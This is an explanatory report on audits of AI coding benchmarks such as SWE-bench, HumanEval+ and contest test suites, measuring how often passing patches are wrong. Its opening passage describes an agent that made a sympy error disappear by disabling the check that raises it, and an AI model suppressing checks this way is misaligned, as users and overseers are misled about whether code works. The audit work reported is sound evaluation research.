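The function `im` gives the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, it returns an unevaluated expression instead of 0, and Python treats that expression as true. The agent got rid of the resulting false error by disabling the check that raises it. When PatchDiff's test calls `Point2D(I, 1, evaluate=False)`, where `I` is the square root of −1, the developer's version raises the error but the agent's version doesn't. This is the same kind of mistake as GenProg's deletions, though more selective.

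PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). The projects' other tests had missed 215 of these. But a difference isn't necessarily an error, so the researchers inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

Of the 22 wrong patches, 11 broke something that used to work and 6 fixed only part of the problem. Three made unnecessary changes that caused harm, and two contained plain coding errors. For two of the four correct patches, the developer's fix included a change unrelated to the issue. For the other two, PatchDiff's test used an input the program was never meant to handle.

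Most of the undecided cases depended on details that the issue didn't specify. In one case, the agent had to make it possible to save figures from matplotlib, a plotting library, without an error. When a saved figure is loaded, its `canvas` is empty in the agent's version but still available in the developer's. The issue doesn't mention the canvas, so either version might be acceptable.

Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all plausible patches were wrong, which would put the agents' scores roughly six percentage points too high. The estimate counts only the patches they were sure were wrong. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the same calculation would give about 31%. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two, or higher if PatchDiff missed errors.

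### Misread logs and missing tests

A patch can also pass because the harness misreads the text log containing the test results. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that this happened regularly in SWE-bench. For some Django tests, the log gives the test's name on one line and a description on the next, followed by "ok". The harness recorded the description as the name, so for one task it listed a test called "Regression for #9362", which doesn't exist.

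Such mistakes affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers corrected how the harness read the logs, 79 patches that had counted as passes turned out to be wrong, as did 64 on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original benchmark. The existing tests were enough to catch these patches.

UTBoost also looks for missing tests. It uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write additional tests, then runs them on the agent's patch and the developer's fix. If the results differ, two of the researchers decide whether the original tests were inadequate.

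One task came from seaborn, a library for drawing statistical charts. Its `PolyFit` function fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, and the issue asked it to cope with missing data. An agent from IBM wrote a patch that, in simplified form, does this:

```python
x = data["x"].dropna()
y = data["y"].dropna()
if len(x) != len(y):
    raise ValueError
```

The patch removes missing values from each column separately and stops with an error if the columns end up with different lengths. The original test had missing values in both columns, and the patch passed. UTBoost added a test with a missing value only in x, which makes the columns unequal in length and triggers the error.

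The researchers found inadequate tests for 26 tasks in Verified and 23 in Lite. On the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests (15.7%) were wrong. On the 23 Lite tasks, 170 of 599 (28.4%) were wrong. Including the log errors, there were 169 wrong passes in Verified and 176 in Lite. These totals are smaller than the sums of the separate counts because some patches appear in both counts.

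The corrections changed 11 of 45 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 of 44 on the Lite leaderboard. Amazon's Q Developer had led Verified with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%. Seven of Q Developer's passing patches and three of devlo's were wrong, so both fell to 53.6%.

### Writing wrong patches on purpose

Boxi Yu led both UTBoost and *SWE-ABS*, the audit that found the missing `str()` in the Django task. Both projects use a language model to write new tests, but SWE-ABS searches much harder for weaknesses, in two stages.

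The first stage increases test coverage. GPT-5 reads the issue, the developer's fix and the original tests, and writes more tests. It then revises any that depend too closely on the developer's code. For example, one of its tests for astropy, an astronomy library, required the exact wording of an error message, but the revised test checks only for a few key words and the names of the columns involved. SWE-ABS then identifies nearby lines that affect the changed code or depend on it, and GPT-5 adds tests for any that no test has reached.

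The second stage is a form of mutation testing. GPT-5 writes up to two patches per task that are deliberately wrong but pass the existing tests. A majority vote of three model judgments then determines whether each patch behaves differently from the developer's fix. If a wrong patch also passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it. If a patch is equivalent to the developer's fix but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

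In another astropy task, a file format uses the word NO to mark missing data, and capital letters aren't supposed to matter. The developer's fix and a deliberately wrong patch differ in one line:

```python
if v.upper() == "NO":         # developer's fix
if v == "NO" or v == "no":    # deliberately wrong patch
```

The original tests use only "NO" and "no", so the wrong patch passes. A test with "No" exposes it. An agent could easily make the same mistake, whereas a traditional mutant might just swap a plus for a minus.

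Yu and colleagues ran the strengthened tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the top 30 agents on the Verified leaderboard, using submissions up to the end of 2025. Of these patches, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new tests, and at least one patch failed on 251 of the 500 tasks. Asking GPT-5 for more tests was enough to make patches fail on 190 tasks. The coverage step raised that to 198, and the deliberately wrong patches raised it to 251.

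The top agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth. Sonar's agent rose from eighth to second, and OpenHands with GPT-5 rose from twentieth to eleventh. All 30 agents changed position, but only 8.4 percentage points had separated first place from thirtieth, so a few tasks could move an agent several places. After the change, TRAE was one task behind fourth place. The larger moves are more informative, because agents differed a lot in the share of their passes they lost. Sonar's agent lost about 14% of its passes, and an early version of the agent Warp lost about 26%.

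The same method had a similar effect on 150 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in several programming languages, so tasks that are hard for agents don't necessarily have good tests. Scores fell by 16.5 points on average, compared with 14.6 on Verified, even though the best agent initially scored only 45.9%.

### How many of the rejections were right?

Tests written with the developer's fix in view can require incidental details of that fix. Before publishing their results, Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks and found over-specific tests in 53 of them (10.6%). They revised or removed those tests. They call the 10.6% a false-negative rate, but Wu and colleagues point out that it isn't the share of correct patches that the tests rejected.

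Even after the repairs, those 53 tasks, about a tenth of the total, account for nearly a quarter of the patches SWE-ABS rejects. Without them, it rejects 1,683 patches instead of 2,184.

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, rechecked 90 of the SWE-ABS verdicts on Django patches, 60 rejections and 30 acceptances. Language models applied written rules to each patch, the three researchers checked the results, and one of them made the final decision. They overturned eight of the rejections. In seven cases the test required a detail that the issue didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test itself was broken. They also found that three of the 30 accepted patches were wrong.

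That left 55 wrong patches. Claude Opus 5.5 then judged whether the issue called for the behaviour that each failing test checked, and found that for 32 of the 55, the issue might not have. So between 20 and 23 of the original 60 rejections were both sound and clearly based on the issue. If the same proportion held for every SWE-ABS rejection, about 7% of the passing patches would clearly violate the issue, instead of 20%.

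The 7% is only a rough guide, since the sample covers one project and a language model made the crucial judgment. The share of patches that are wrong is probably higher, because issues rarely list the existing features a fix must preserve. The sympy issue didn't include the requirement that `Point2D` keep rejecting imaginary coordinates, but a patch that stops it from doing so is still wrong.

### A separate search for each patch

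UTBoost and SWE-ABS apply the same set of new tests to every patch for a task. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines each patch individually. A language-model agent breaks the task description into requirements, notes which the official tests cover, and checks the patch for possible violations. It then writes a test for each problem it suspects. Each test must fail on the patch and pass on the reference solution.

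A second agent then decides whether the task description requires the behaviour in question. It may not infer requirements from the reference solution. A patch counts as wrong only if it fails at least one test that this agent considers valid. If the description is too vague to tell, TestJack can report a fault in the task instead of the patch.

In one task, agents had to let users of a small programming language assign values to selected positions in a list. One patch copied the values one at a time, which works when they come from a separate list, as they do in the official tests. But suppose a list `a` holds 1, 2, 3 and the user writes `a[::-1] = a`, which should reverse it. The patch first copies the 1 into the last position, overwriting the 3 before copying it to the first. The list ends up as 1, 2, 1 instead of 3, 2, 1.

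Yao and colleagues applied TestJack to SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and three newer benchmarks: DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon. Models including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 8,862 attempts, of which 4,487 passed the official tests. TestJack found 1,545 of these passing attempts (34.4%) to be wrong. Counting these as failures lowers the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%.

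This October 2026 audit covers the newest models described here, although stronger ones have since come out. The failing tests are solid evidence that the patches behave differently from the reference solutions. It is less certain whether the tasks required the reference behaviour, because that judgement came from a language model.

The second agent's review matters because a test can pass on the reference solution and still reject other correct patches. In *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write tests for 619 tasks and ran them on large collections of agents' patches. The best system's tests failed on the buggy program and passed on the reference solution for 59% of tasks. They did this and also accepted the correct patches and rejected the wrong ones for only 9% of tasks. The benchmarks' own tests determined which patches counted as correct, so some of the model-written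 tests' apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes.

### Why the rates can't be pooled

These percentages measure different things, so averaging them, or dividing all the wrong patches by all the patches examined, would not give a meaningful overall rate.

| Audit | Patches examined | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, projects' other tests | 877 from three agents | 68 failed a developer's test | 8% |
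| Wang and colleagues, PatchDiff | the same 877 | 260 behaved differently from the developer's fix | 30% |
| Yu and colleagues, UTBoost | 584 for 26 tasks with inadequate tests | 92 failed a new test | 16% |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 2,184 failed a new test | 20% |
| Yao and colleagues, TestJack | 4,487 from five benchmarks | 1,545 broke a requirement, according to a model | 34% |

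The same tests can give very different error rates on different sets of patches. UTBoost's 16% covers only tasks whose tests the researchers had already found inadequate. SWE-ABS ran UTBoost's tests on its own 11,041 patches, which covered the whole benchmark, and the tests rejected 105, or about 1%.

The number of wrong patches found depends just as much on how thoroughly a study searches. SWE-ABS rejected 2,184 of those same 11,041 patches, about twenty times as many as UTBoost. The UTBoost and PatchDiff studies both include an older version of OpenHands with the same score of 53.0%, or 265 passing patches. UTBoost's corrections removed six of those passes. The projects' other tests found 19 wrong patches, and PatchDiff found 72 that behaved differently from the developer's fix.

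The audits also define a wrong patch differently. PatchDiff's 260 patches include some that are probably correct. SWE-ABS counts a patch as wrong if it behaves differently from the developer's fix on anything the tests check, excluding requirements the researchers considered unfair. TestJack counts a patch as wrong only if it violates the task description. By that standard, the 25 Django patches that can't handle a numeric password might be right or wrong, depending on how the reviewer reads the ticket.

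Some audits review tasks rather than patches. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reviewed the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and kept 642, after repairing some of them. It repaired or discarded some tasks because their tests were inadequate and others because their instructions contradicted the tests, so the number of discarded tasks doesn't show how many passing patches were wrong.

Wu and colleagues decline to calculate an overall rate, for two reasons. Adding the 68 wrong patches among 877 to the 2,184 among 11,041 in the SWE-ABS audit would give 19%, but this would mostly reflect the SWE-ABS result because that audit was so much larger. It would also combine a light check of some agents with a thorough check of others.

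The share of passing fixes found to be wrong rose from 8% in 2025 to 34% in 2026, but researchers tested the patches more thoroughly in the later audits, so the rise doesn't show that agents are getting worse. Adding tests to a fixed set of patches can lower the number that pass but can't raise it.

A fair comparison over time has to use the same tasks and tests for every model. SWE-ABS comes close to this with 29 models that worked only through a command line. Its new tests rejected between 21% and 34% of each model's passing patches. They rejected 28% for GPT-4o, from 2024, and its score fell from 23.2% to 16.8%. They rejected 22% for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, and its score fell from 74.4% to 58.0%. Even with the new tests, the newer model solved more than three times as many tasks, but the share of its passing patches that they rejected was only slightly lower. Claude Opus 4.5 had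 also passed many harder tasks that GPT-4o failed, and its extra mistakes may have come from those.

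## What do human reviewers find in patches that pass?

Most audits of agents' patches rely on a person to decide whether a difference in behaviour matters. People can notice faults that no test covers, but they also misread code and disagree with one another. PatchDiff's researchers could not reach a verdict on most of the patches they inspected. Reviewers on real projects also reject working code because it is hard to read or maintain, so a rejected patch isn't necessarily wrong.

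### How often do reviewers agree?

Le, Bao and colleagues (2018), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, recruited 35 professional developers to judge 189 patches that eight older repair tools, including GenProg and Nopol, had produced for Java programs. Five developers compared each patch with the original developer's fix and said whether the two were semantically equivalent or answered "I don't know".

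All five developers gave the same answer for 118 of the 189 patches (62%), calling 95 wrong and 23 correct. For 187 patches, most of the developers gave the same answer. The average *Cohen's kappa* between pairs of developers was 0.69. Kappa measures how much more often two people agree than they would by chance, from 0 if they agree no more often to 1 if they always agree. If two reviewers each call 80% of patches wrong, they would agree 68% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.69 would mean they agree about 90% of the time.

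Reviewers disagreed more often about correct patches than about wrong ones. At least one reviewer disagreed with the majority on 12 of the 35 patches it called correct (34%), compared with 20 of the 152 it called wrong (13%). This suggests that a single reviewer is more likely to reject a good patch than to accept a bad one.

Some of the disagreement probably came from haste. The researchers asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to look at the patch again, without telling them they had been in the minority. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to match the majority.

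The people who built the repair tools had already labelled these patches, and their labels matched the majority's for 166 of the 187. When the builders were wrong, they were usually too generous. The majority rejected 10 of the 43 patches the builders had called correct, but accepted only 2 of the 135 the builders had called wrong.

Le and colleagues also ran tests generated by DiffTGen and Randoop on the patches. The tests exposed 51 wrong patches, all among the 152 that a majority of reviewers had called wrong. Reviewers therefore caught about three times as many wrong patches as these tests did. But reviewers also miss errors, as Ye and colleagues' generated tests later showed.

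### Four maintainers and 296 pull requests

Project maintainers decide whether to *merge* a change, or add it to the project's main code. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a study of how often maintainers would merge agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR recruited two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of pytest. Together, these projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

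The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests (changes submitted for review) written by five models: Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.7 and 4.5, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. Of the pull requests, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed and served as a check on whether the tests wrongly rejected patches. This happened on only one of the 27 tasks those 31 covered.

METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches, all merged years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each patch. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub as usual, but without the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on a new pull request. METR told them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any.

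The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged them. Standards may have changed since then, and some of the decisions depend on taste. On average, the maintainers rated the human patches 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections must have been over small matters.

METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for this strictness. About 56% of the agents' attempts passed the tests, and the maintainers would have merged about 21%. The adjustment raises the second figure to a little over 30%, which is 24 percentage points below the pass rate (with a standard error of 2.7). Among patches that passed, the adjustment raises the share accepted from under 40% to about 55%, so roughly half of the passing patches would not be merged.

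The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good patches from people and from agents at the same rate, and that they never accept a patch they should have rejected. If they accepted one in ten unfit patches, the estimated share of passing patches that were fit to merge would fall from 55% to about 47%. The baseline could also be too high, because a maintainer might recognise a change that the project had already merged. That would make the adjusted scores for agents too low.

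The agents' patches had more than minor problems. Even when METR counted a patch as acceptable if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the agents' adjusted scores were only about half their test scores. About 85% of the human patches met this standard.

An earlier study by METR was much smaller, with 18 tasks and one model. METR's own staff reviewed the code, and they knew that an AI had written it. The tasks were also far larger. The human fixes changed more than 500 lines on average, compared with about 17 in the later study, so the results aren't directly comparable.

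Even the later study doesn't show that agents can't write mergeable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their code after getting comments. METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models are much stronger.

The scores from maintainers also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but the evidence for this is weak. The standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the difference was in the opposite direction.

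### Wrong, or just not good enough?

The maintainers gave a main reason for most of their rejections:

- *Core functionality*: the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- *Breaks other code*: the patch damages something else in the project.
- *Code quality*: the code is long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.

Only the first two make a patch incorrect. A badly written patch can still do what its user wanted on every input.

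The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also had more that passed the tests and failed on core functionality. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more patches accepted than 3.7, but many more that passed the tests and fell short only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly by writing better code. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models.

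Maintainers would turn down half of the passing patches. The tests may be missing real faults, or the maintainers may be asking for more than correctness. The PatchDiff study implied that between 11% and 31% of passing patches on SWE-bench Verified were wrong, while METR's adjusted share of unmergeable patches is about 45%. If the maintainers spotted every wrong patch, faults would explain between a quarter and two thirds of the rejections, and quality would explain the rest. This is a rough estimate because the studies covered different agents, but it suggests that both explanations are partly right.

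A maintainer's verdict is also harder to check than a failed test. METR asked maintainers for a reason, a written comment and a confidence score, but not for an input on which the patch fails. Qi and colleagues backed their verdicts on GenProg's patches with tests that those patches failed.

### Turning review comments into tests

Agents may break a project's rules simply because nobody told them the rules. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined this possibility by turning code reviewers' requests into separate tests.

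One such request concerned a patch to Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor had written a way to leave certain extra fields out of the library's output. It worked, but it changed a public format that other people's code might rely on. A reviewer suggested adding a new parameter instead, and the contributor did. A patch can pass a test that checks that the fields are left out but fail one that checks that the old format still works.

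To build the benchmark, He and colleagues used a language model to collect requests like this from real reviews. An agent then planted a bug in another project where a similar requirement would make sense, and wrote separate tests for the bug and for the requirement. The researchers inspected every task that passed automatic screening and kept 303, from 75 Python projects.

In one task, a data-table library silently accepts a type of number that it can't export, and the issue asks for an error instead. The reviewer's requirement is that the error message must name the type. In outline:

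```python
# fixes the bug but breaks the requirement
raise NotImplementedError("unsupported type")

# does both
raise NotImplementedError(f"unsupported type: {dtype}")
```

Four models attempted every task twice, once with the requirement in the instructions and once without it.

| | Patches that fixed the bug | Of these, broke the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement left out | about 706 | about 346 (49%) |
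| Requirement stated | 644 | 221 (34%) |

The first row is calculated from the published percentages. For GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models, stating the requirement cut the share of bug-fixing patches that violated it from 45% to 30%. Not knowing the requirement explains some of the failures, but most of them remained even when the agent was told it. Stating the requirement also seems to have made the main task harder, since fewer patches fixed the bug. Each model had only one attempt per task under each condition, so part of that drop in fixes may be chance.

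A patch that breaks a requirement stated in the instructions is wrong, because it doesn't do what the user asked. If the instructions leave the requirement out, whether the patch is wrong depends on whether a competent programmer would have known about it. Some of the requirements are close to ordinary correctness. Some require a fix to cover more than the reported case, and Yu and colleagues would call a narrower patch an incomplete fix. GPT-5.5's bug-fixing patches met 63% of these requirements, and 82% of those to treat a missing value differently from an empty one.

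The 34% doesn't estimate how often agents break reviewers' requirements in everyday work, because He et al. kept a task only if they had a natural-looking patch that fixed the bug but broke the requirement. The comparison between the two rows is more informative than either percentage alone.

### Grading by what a maintainer would merge

Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around whether a maintainer would merge a patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks for their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as *blockers*, which a patch must meet before they would merge it. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

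Tests check the patch's behaviour, and other software checks that it doesn't change more of the project than it should. A language model, rather than a person, judges whether the patch meets the maintainers' standards on matters such as readability.

One blocker shows how far "unmergeable" can be from "wrong". The task was to write a C++ function, `LOG_WARNING`, and use it for every warning that a program prints. Some warnings run over several lines. Simplified, the maintainer's way of printing them and Claude Opus 4.8's look like this:

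```cpp
// what the maintainer wanted
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n"
              << "second line\n";

// what Claude Opus 4.8 wrote
LOG_WARNING() << "first line\n";
std::cerr << "second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages, so no test of the program's output could distinguish them. But if somebody later changes `LOG_WARNING` to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go there. The maintainer had good reason to object, although the program works correctly today. The agent also arguably didn't follow its instructions, which were to use the new function for all warnings.

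Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness, which covers correctness conditions that the instructions don't state but an agent could work out from the code. For example, if the prompt reports a bug in one function and a similar function nearby has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Patches that fail these criteria are wrong in the ordinary sense, unlike the `LOG_WARNING` patch.

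The new version also shows that maintainers sometimes merge faulty code. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project adopted. Cognition says its checks often found edge cases that the adopted change handled badly. In one project, the checks found a security hole, which Cognition reported to the maintainers.

Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with a score of 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a new top score of 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. The score can be lower than the share of patches that maintainers would merge, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose points for style. The share that clears every blocker must therefore be at least 49.1%, and it would be about 58% if those patches earned 85% of the available points on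 average. The remaining patches are not necessarily wrong, since a patch can score zero for a fault like the one in the `LOG_WARNING` task.

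## Do newly written programs and database queries show the same gap?

Many wrong bug fixes either break part of a program that mostly worked or repair too little. A model that writes a program from scratch has no working code to break, but tests still miss some of its mistakes. Researchers have measured how many they miss in short functions, programming contest solutions and database queries.

### Short functions

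One HumanEval exercise asks for a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. Simplified, ChatGPT's answer was:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
```

The first line produces the right answer, but the second can change its order because Python doesn't guarantee the order of a set. In practice, a small set of whole numbers from 0 to 7 comes out in ascending order. The function passes the original tests because their correct answers are lists such as [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. When both inputs are [6, 8, 1], it returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

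Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, used this example to introduce EvalPlus, a tool that adds tests to an existing benchmark. They used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+:

1. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and a few existing test inputs, then writes about 30 new inputs per exercise, aiming for difficult cases.
2. A simpler program alters these inputs according to their type. It adds or subtracts 1 from a number, repeats or removes part of a string, or drops, duplicates or changes an item in a list. Each valid new input joins the pool and can be altered again, until there are about 1,000 or an hour has passed.
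3. A filter discards inputs that the function was never meant to handle. For 83 of the 164 exercises, the researchers wrote explicit conditions, such as `assert n > 0`.
4. The reference solution runs on every remaining input, and its outputs become the expected results.

This raised the average number of tests per exercise from 9.6 to 764, about 80 times as many. (The 9.6 includes four exercises with more than 100 random checks each. Without them, the average is 7.3.)

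The last step works only if the reference solutions are right, and 18 of HumanEval's 164 were not. Ten had faulty logic, five mishandled unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow. One was supposed to check whether a date is valid. Simplified, its rule for the months with 30 days was:

```python
short_months = [4, 6, 9, 11]
if month in short_months and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
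```

Python applies `and` before `or`, so this rule rejects day 31 in every month, including December. None of the original tests revealed this. Liu and colleagues rewrote all the reference solutions before using them to grade anything.

In 2023, GPT-4 scored 88.4% on HumanEval but 76.2% on HumanEval+. Of its 145 programs that passed HumanEval, 20 (14%) were wrong. So were 16 of ChatGPT's 120 passing programs and 7 of the 117 from Phind-CodeLlama, an open model that overtook ChatGPT on HumanEval+. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 28.9%, is relative to the original score and applies to models allowed 100 attempts per exercise.

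Most of the 764 tests turned out to be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues looked for small sets that would do the same job, and scored GPT-4 on each:

| Tests used | Average per exercise | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Plus tests chosen to reach more of the code | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Plus tests chosen to catch mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Plus tests chosen to catch other models' wrong programs | 13.8 | 78.7% |
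| All of HumanEval+ | 764 | 76.2% |

About four extra tests per exercise, chosen because they had caught other models' mistakes, accounted for most of the drop, so different models evidently make many of the same mistakes. Tests chosen to catch mutants produced less than half the drop that the full suite did.

HumanEval+ is now too easy to tell the best models apart. In *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies with new experiments, Kadam (2026) reports that the strongest models score close to the maximum and that models have probably seen the exercises or their solutions in training. Even older models score about 90%. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports 89.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with a plain prompt, and 91.5% for o3-mini with the best of 27 prompts. Changing only the prompt moved GPT-4o's score by 12.8 points, slightly more than the extra tests lowered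 GPT-4's score in 2023.

A model that scores 91.5% on HumanEval+ can have a plausible but wrong program, of the kind the larger suite detects, for at most 8.5% of the exercises. The original tests are as weak as before, and the gap on these exercises has narrowed only because models now get most of them right.

Some of the improvement may come from memorization. Kadam tried ten techniques for making models write tidier, faster or safer code. For the two models with the highest initial scores, almost all the techniques lowered the HumanEval+ score, one by as much as 9.9 points. On contest problems published after the models' training, none made a clear difference. The models may have memorized good answers to the HumanEval exercises and done worse when the techniques pushed them to write something else.

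### Programming contests

Contest problems are harder than HumanEval's exercises and more precisely specified. Each one gives the input format, the largest permitted input, a time limit and one or two examples. A server runs each submission on hidden tests, and a program that gives the right answers too slowly counts as wrong.

Official tests are often secret or incomplete, so researchers have had to assemble their own. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, checked how well such test collections worked. For each collection, they took 50 problems that a small model had apparently solved and read one accepted program per problem.

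| Collection | Tests per problem | Accepted programs that were wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, before extra tests | 12 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 204 | 4% | 46% |

These figures are so high partly because the model was weak and had many attempts at each problem: 200 on HumanEval, 10,000 on APPS and a million on CodeContests. The resampling experiments showed the same effect. The 4% is also uncertain because it is only two programs out of 50.

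Li and colleagues created the extra tests for CodeContests, their own collection, by altering existing inputs and running 30 correct human solutions on each new one. If all 30 gave the same output, that became the expected answer. They also dropped problems with too few tests from the evaluation sets. The new tests were much better at catching wrong answers than at catching slow programs. Codeforces, the contest website that supplied the problems, doesn't show tests longer than about 400 characters in full, so the large inputs that would expose a slow program were often missing.

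Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OJBench*, avoided this difficulty by using tests released by the contest organisers. Their benchmark has 232 problems from China's national olympiad and the International Collegiate Programming Contest, with an average of 32 tests each. They first checked the tests by running contestants' correct submissions. When they graded models on a growing share of the tests, every model's score fell, including those of o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest. Some fall was to be expected, but it shows that the stronger models also wrote programs that passed the first tests and failed later ones.

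The time limits also had a large effect. On its first attempt, o4-mini solved 46% of the problems in C++ but 33% in Python, which runs more slowly. Some of the failed Python programs may have used a method that would have been fast enough in C++.

### Tests that reject good contest programs

A contest judge's verdict can serve as an answer key because the official tests are usually thorough. In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used these verdicts to grade several sets of tests. They counted how often each set disagreed with the judge across 7,538 problems and about 196,000 human submissions, half of which were correct.

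| Tests | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 7.7% | 46.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| TACO | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| HardTests | 12.1% | 25.8% |
| AutoCode | 3.7% | 14.1% |

The first column is the chance that a wrong program passes, whereas the AlphaCode study measured the share of passing programs that were wrong. When half the submissions are correct, about 4% of the programs that AutoCode's tests accept are wrong.

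False rejections were the larger problem for all five sets. Zhou and colleagues blame many of them on invalid inputs. If a problem's rules exclude empty lists, a correct program may crash on one, and a test that supplies an empty list will reject that program. AutoCode therefore begins by building a *validator*, a program that checks whether an input obeys the problem's rules. A language model writes 10 valid inputs and 30 that break a rule only slightly, then writes three validators. AutoCode keeps the validator that classifies the 40 inputs most accurately.

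It then generates tests by covering every small case, producing random and extreme values, and building large inputs designed to make slow methods run out of time. Finally, a *checker* compares a program's output with the reference solution's. Many problems have more than one right answer (any shortest route through a maze, for example), so requiring an exact match would reject some correct programs. AutoCode picks the checker from three candidates, in the same way as it picks the validator.

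On a second set of 720 recent Codeforces problems, the tests accepted 1.3% of wrong programs and rejected 1.2% of correct ones. These problems were meant to be harder to write tests for, but AutoCode also used a stronger model, GPT-5 instead of o3, and the submissions came from language models instead of people. Any of these changes could have affected the rates.

### Attacking one program at a time

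AutoCode writes one set of tests for each problem. On Codeforces, contestants can "hack" a rival's accepted program by reading it and finding a valid input that breaks it. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) automates this. Its agent reads the problem and one particular program, runs small experiments on the program, and writes an input meant to make it fail. The expected answer comes from a trusted solution.

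Random inputs would almost never expose some of these failures. For example, a program may compare long strings by reducing each one to a number, called a hash. It will then treat two different strings as equal if they have the same hash. If the program uses a fixed hash formula, CodeHacker can calculate such a pair. Only about 0.4% of the submissions had this weakness, and CodeHacker broke all of them.

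Shi and colleagues began with tests from CodeContests+, corrected its validators and checkers, and added the successful attacks. On 2,000 problems, the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted fell from about 15% to 4%, while the share of correct programs they rejected stayed at about 4%. The acceptance rate for wrong programs is probably higher than 4% in general, because the attacks seem to have targeted wrong programs from the same collection. Zhou and colleagues found that the CodeContests+ tests accepted 8.6% of wrong programs, but on different problems and submissions.

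The scores of models whose programs played no part in the attacks are a better guide:

| Model | Score before | Score after | Passing programs found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 81.6% | 2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.4% | 76.7% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 78.6% | 76.5% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning off | 61.9% | 59.7% | 4% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 51.0% | 47.5% | 7% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. As usual, weaker models have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. The shares are small compared with those in the audits of SWE-bench patches, but they could be underestimates, because finding a counterexample is difficult even when one exists. When Shi and colleagues gave DeepSeek V3.2 programs that the local tests had accepted but the official judge had rejected, it found counterexamples for 65% of them, and for 24% with reasoning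 turned off.

### Two queries, one set of rows

Many companies use language models to let people search a database in plain language. The model turns a question into a query in SQL, the standard language for databases. Benchmarks usually grade the query by running it on one database and comparing the rows it returns with those from a human-written reference query. This tests the query on only one input, even if the database is large.

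Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, give this randomly generated table, shown here without its third column:

| name | age |
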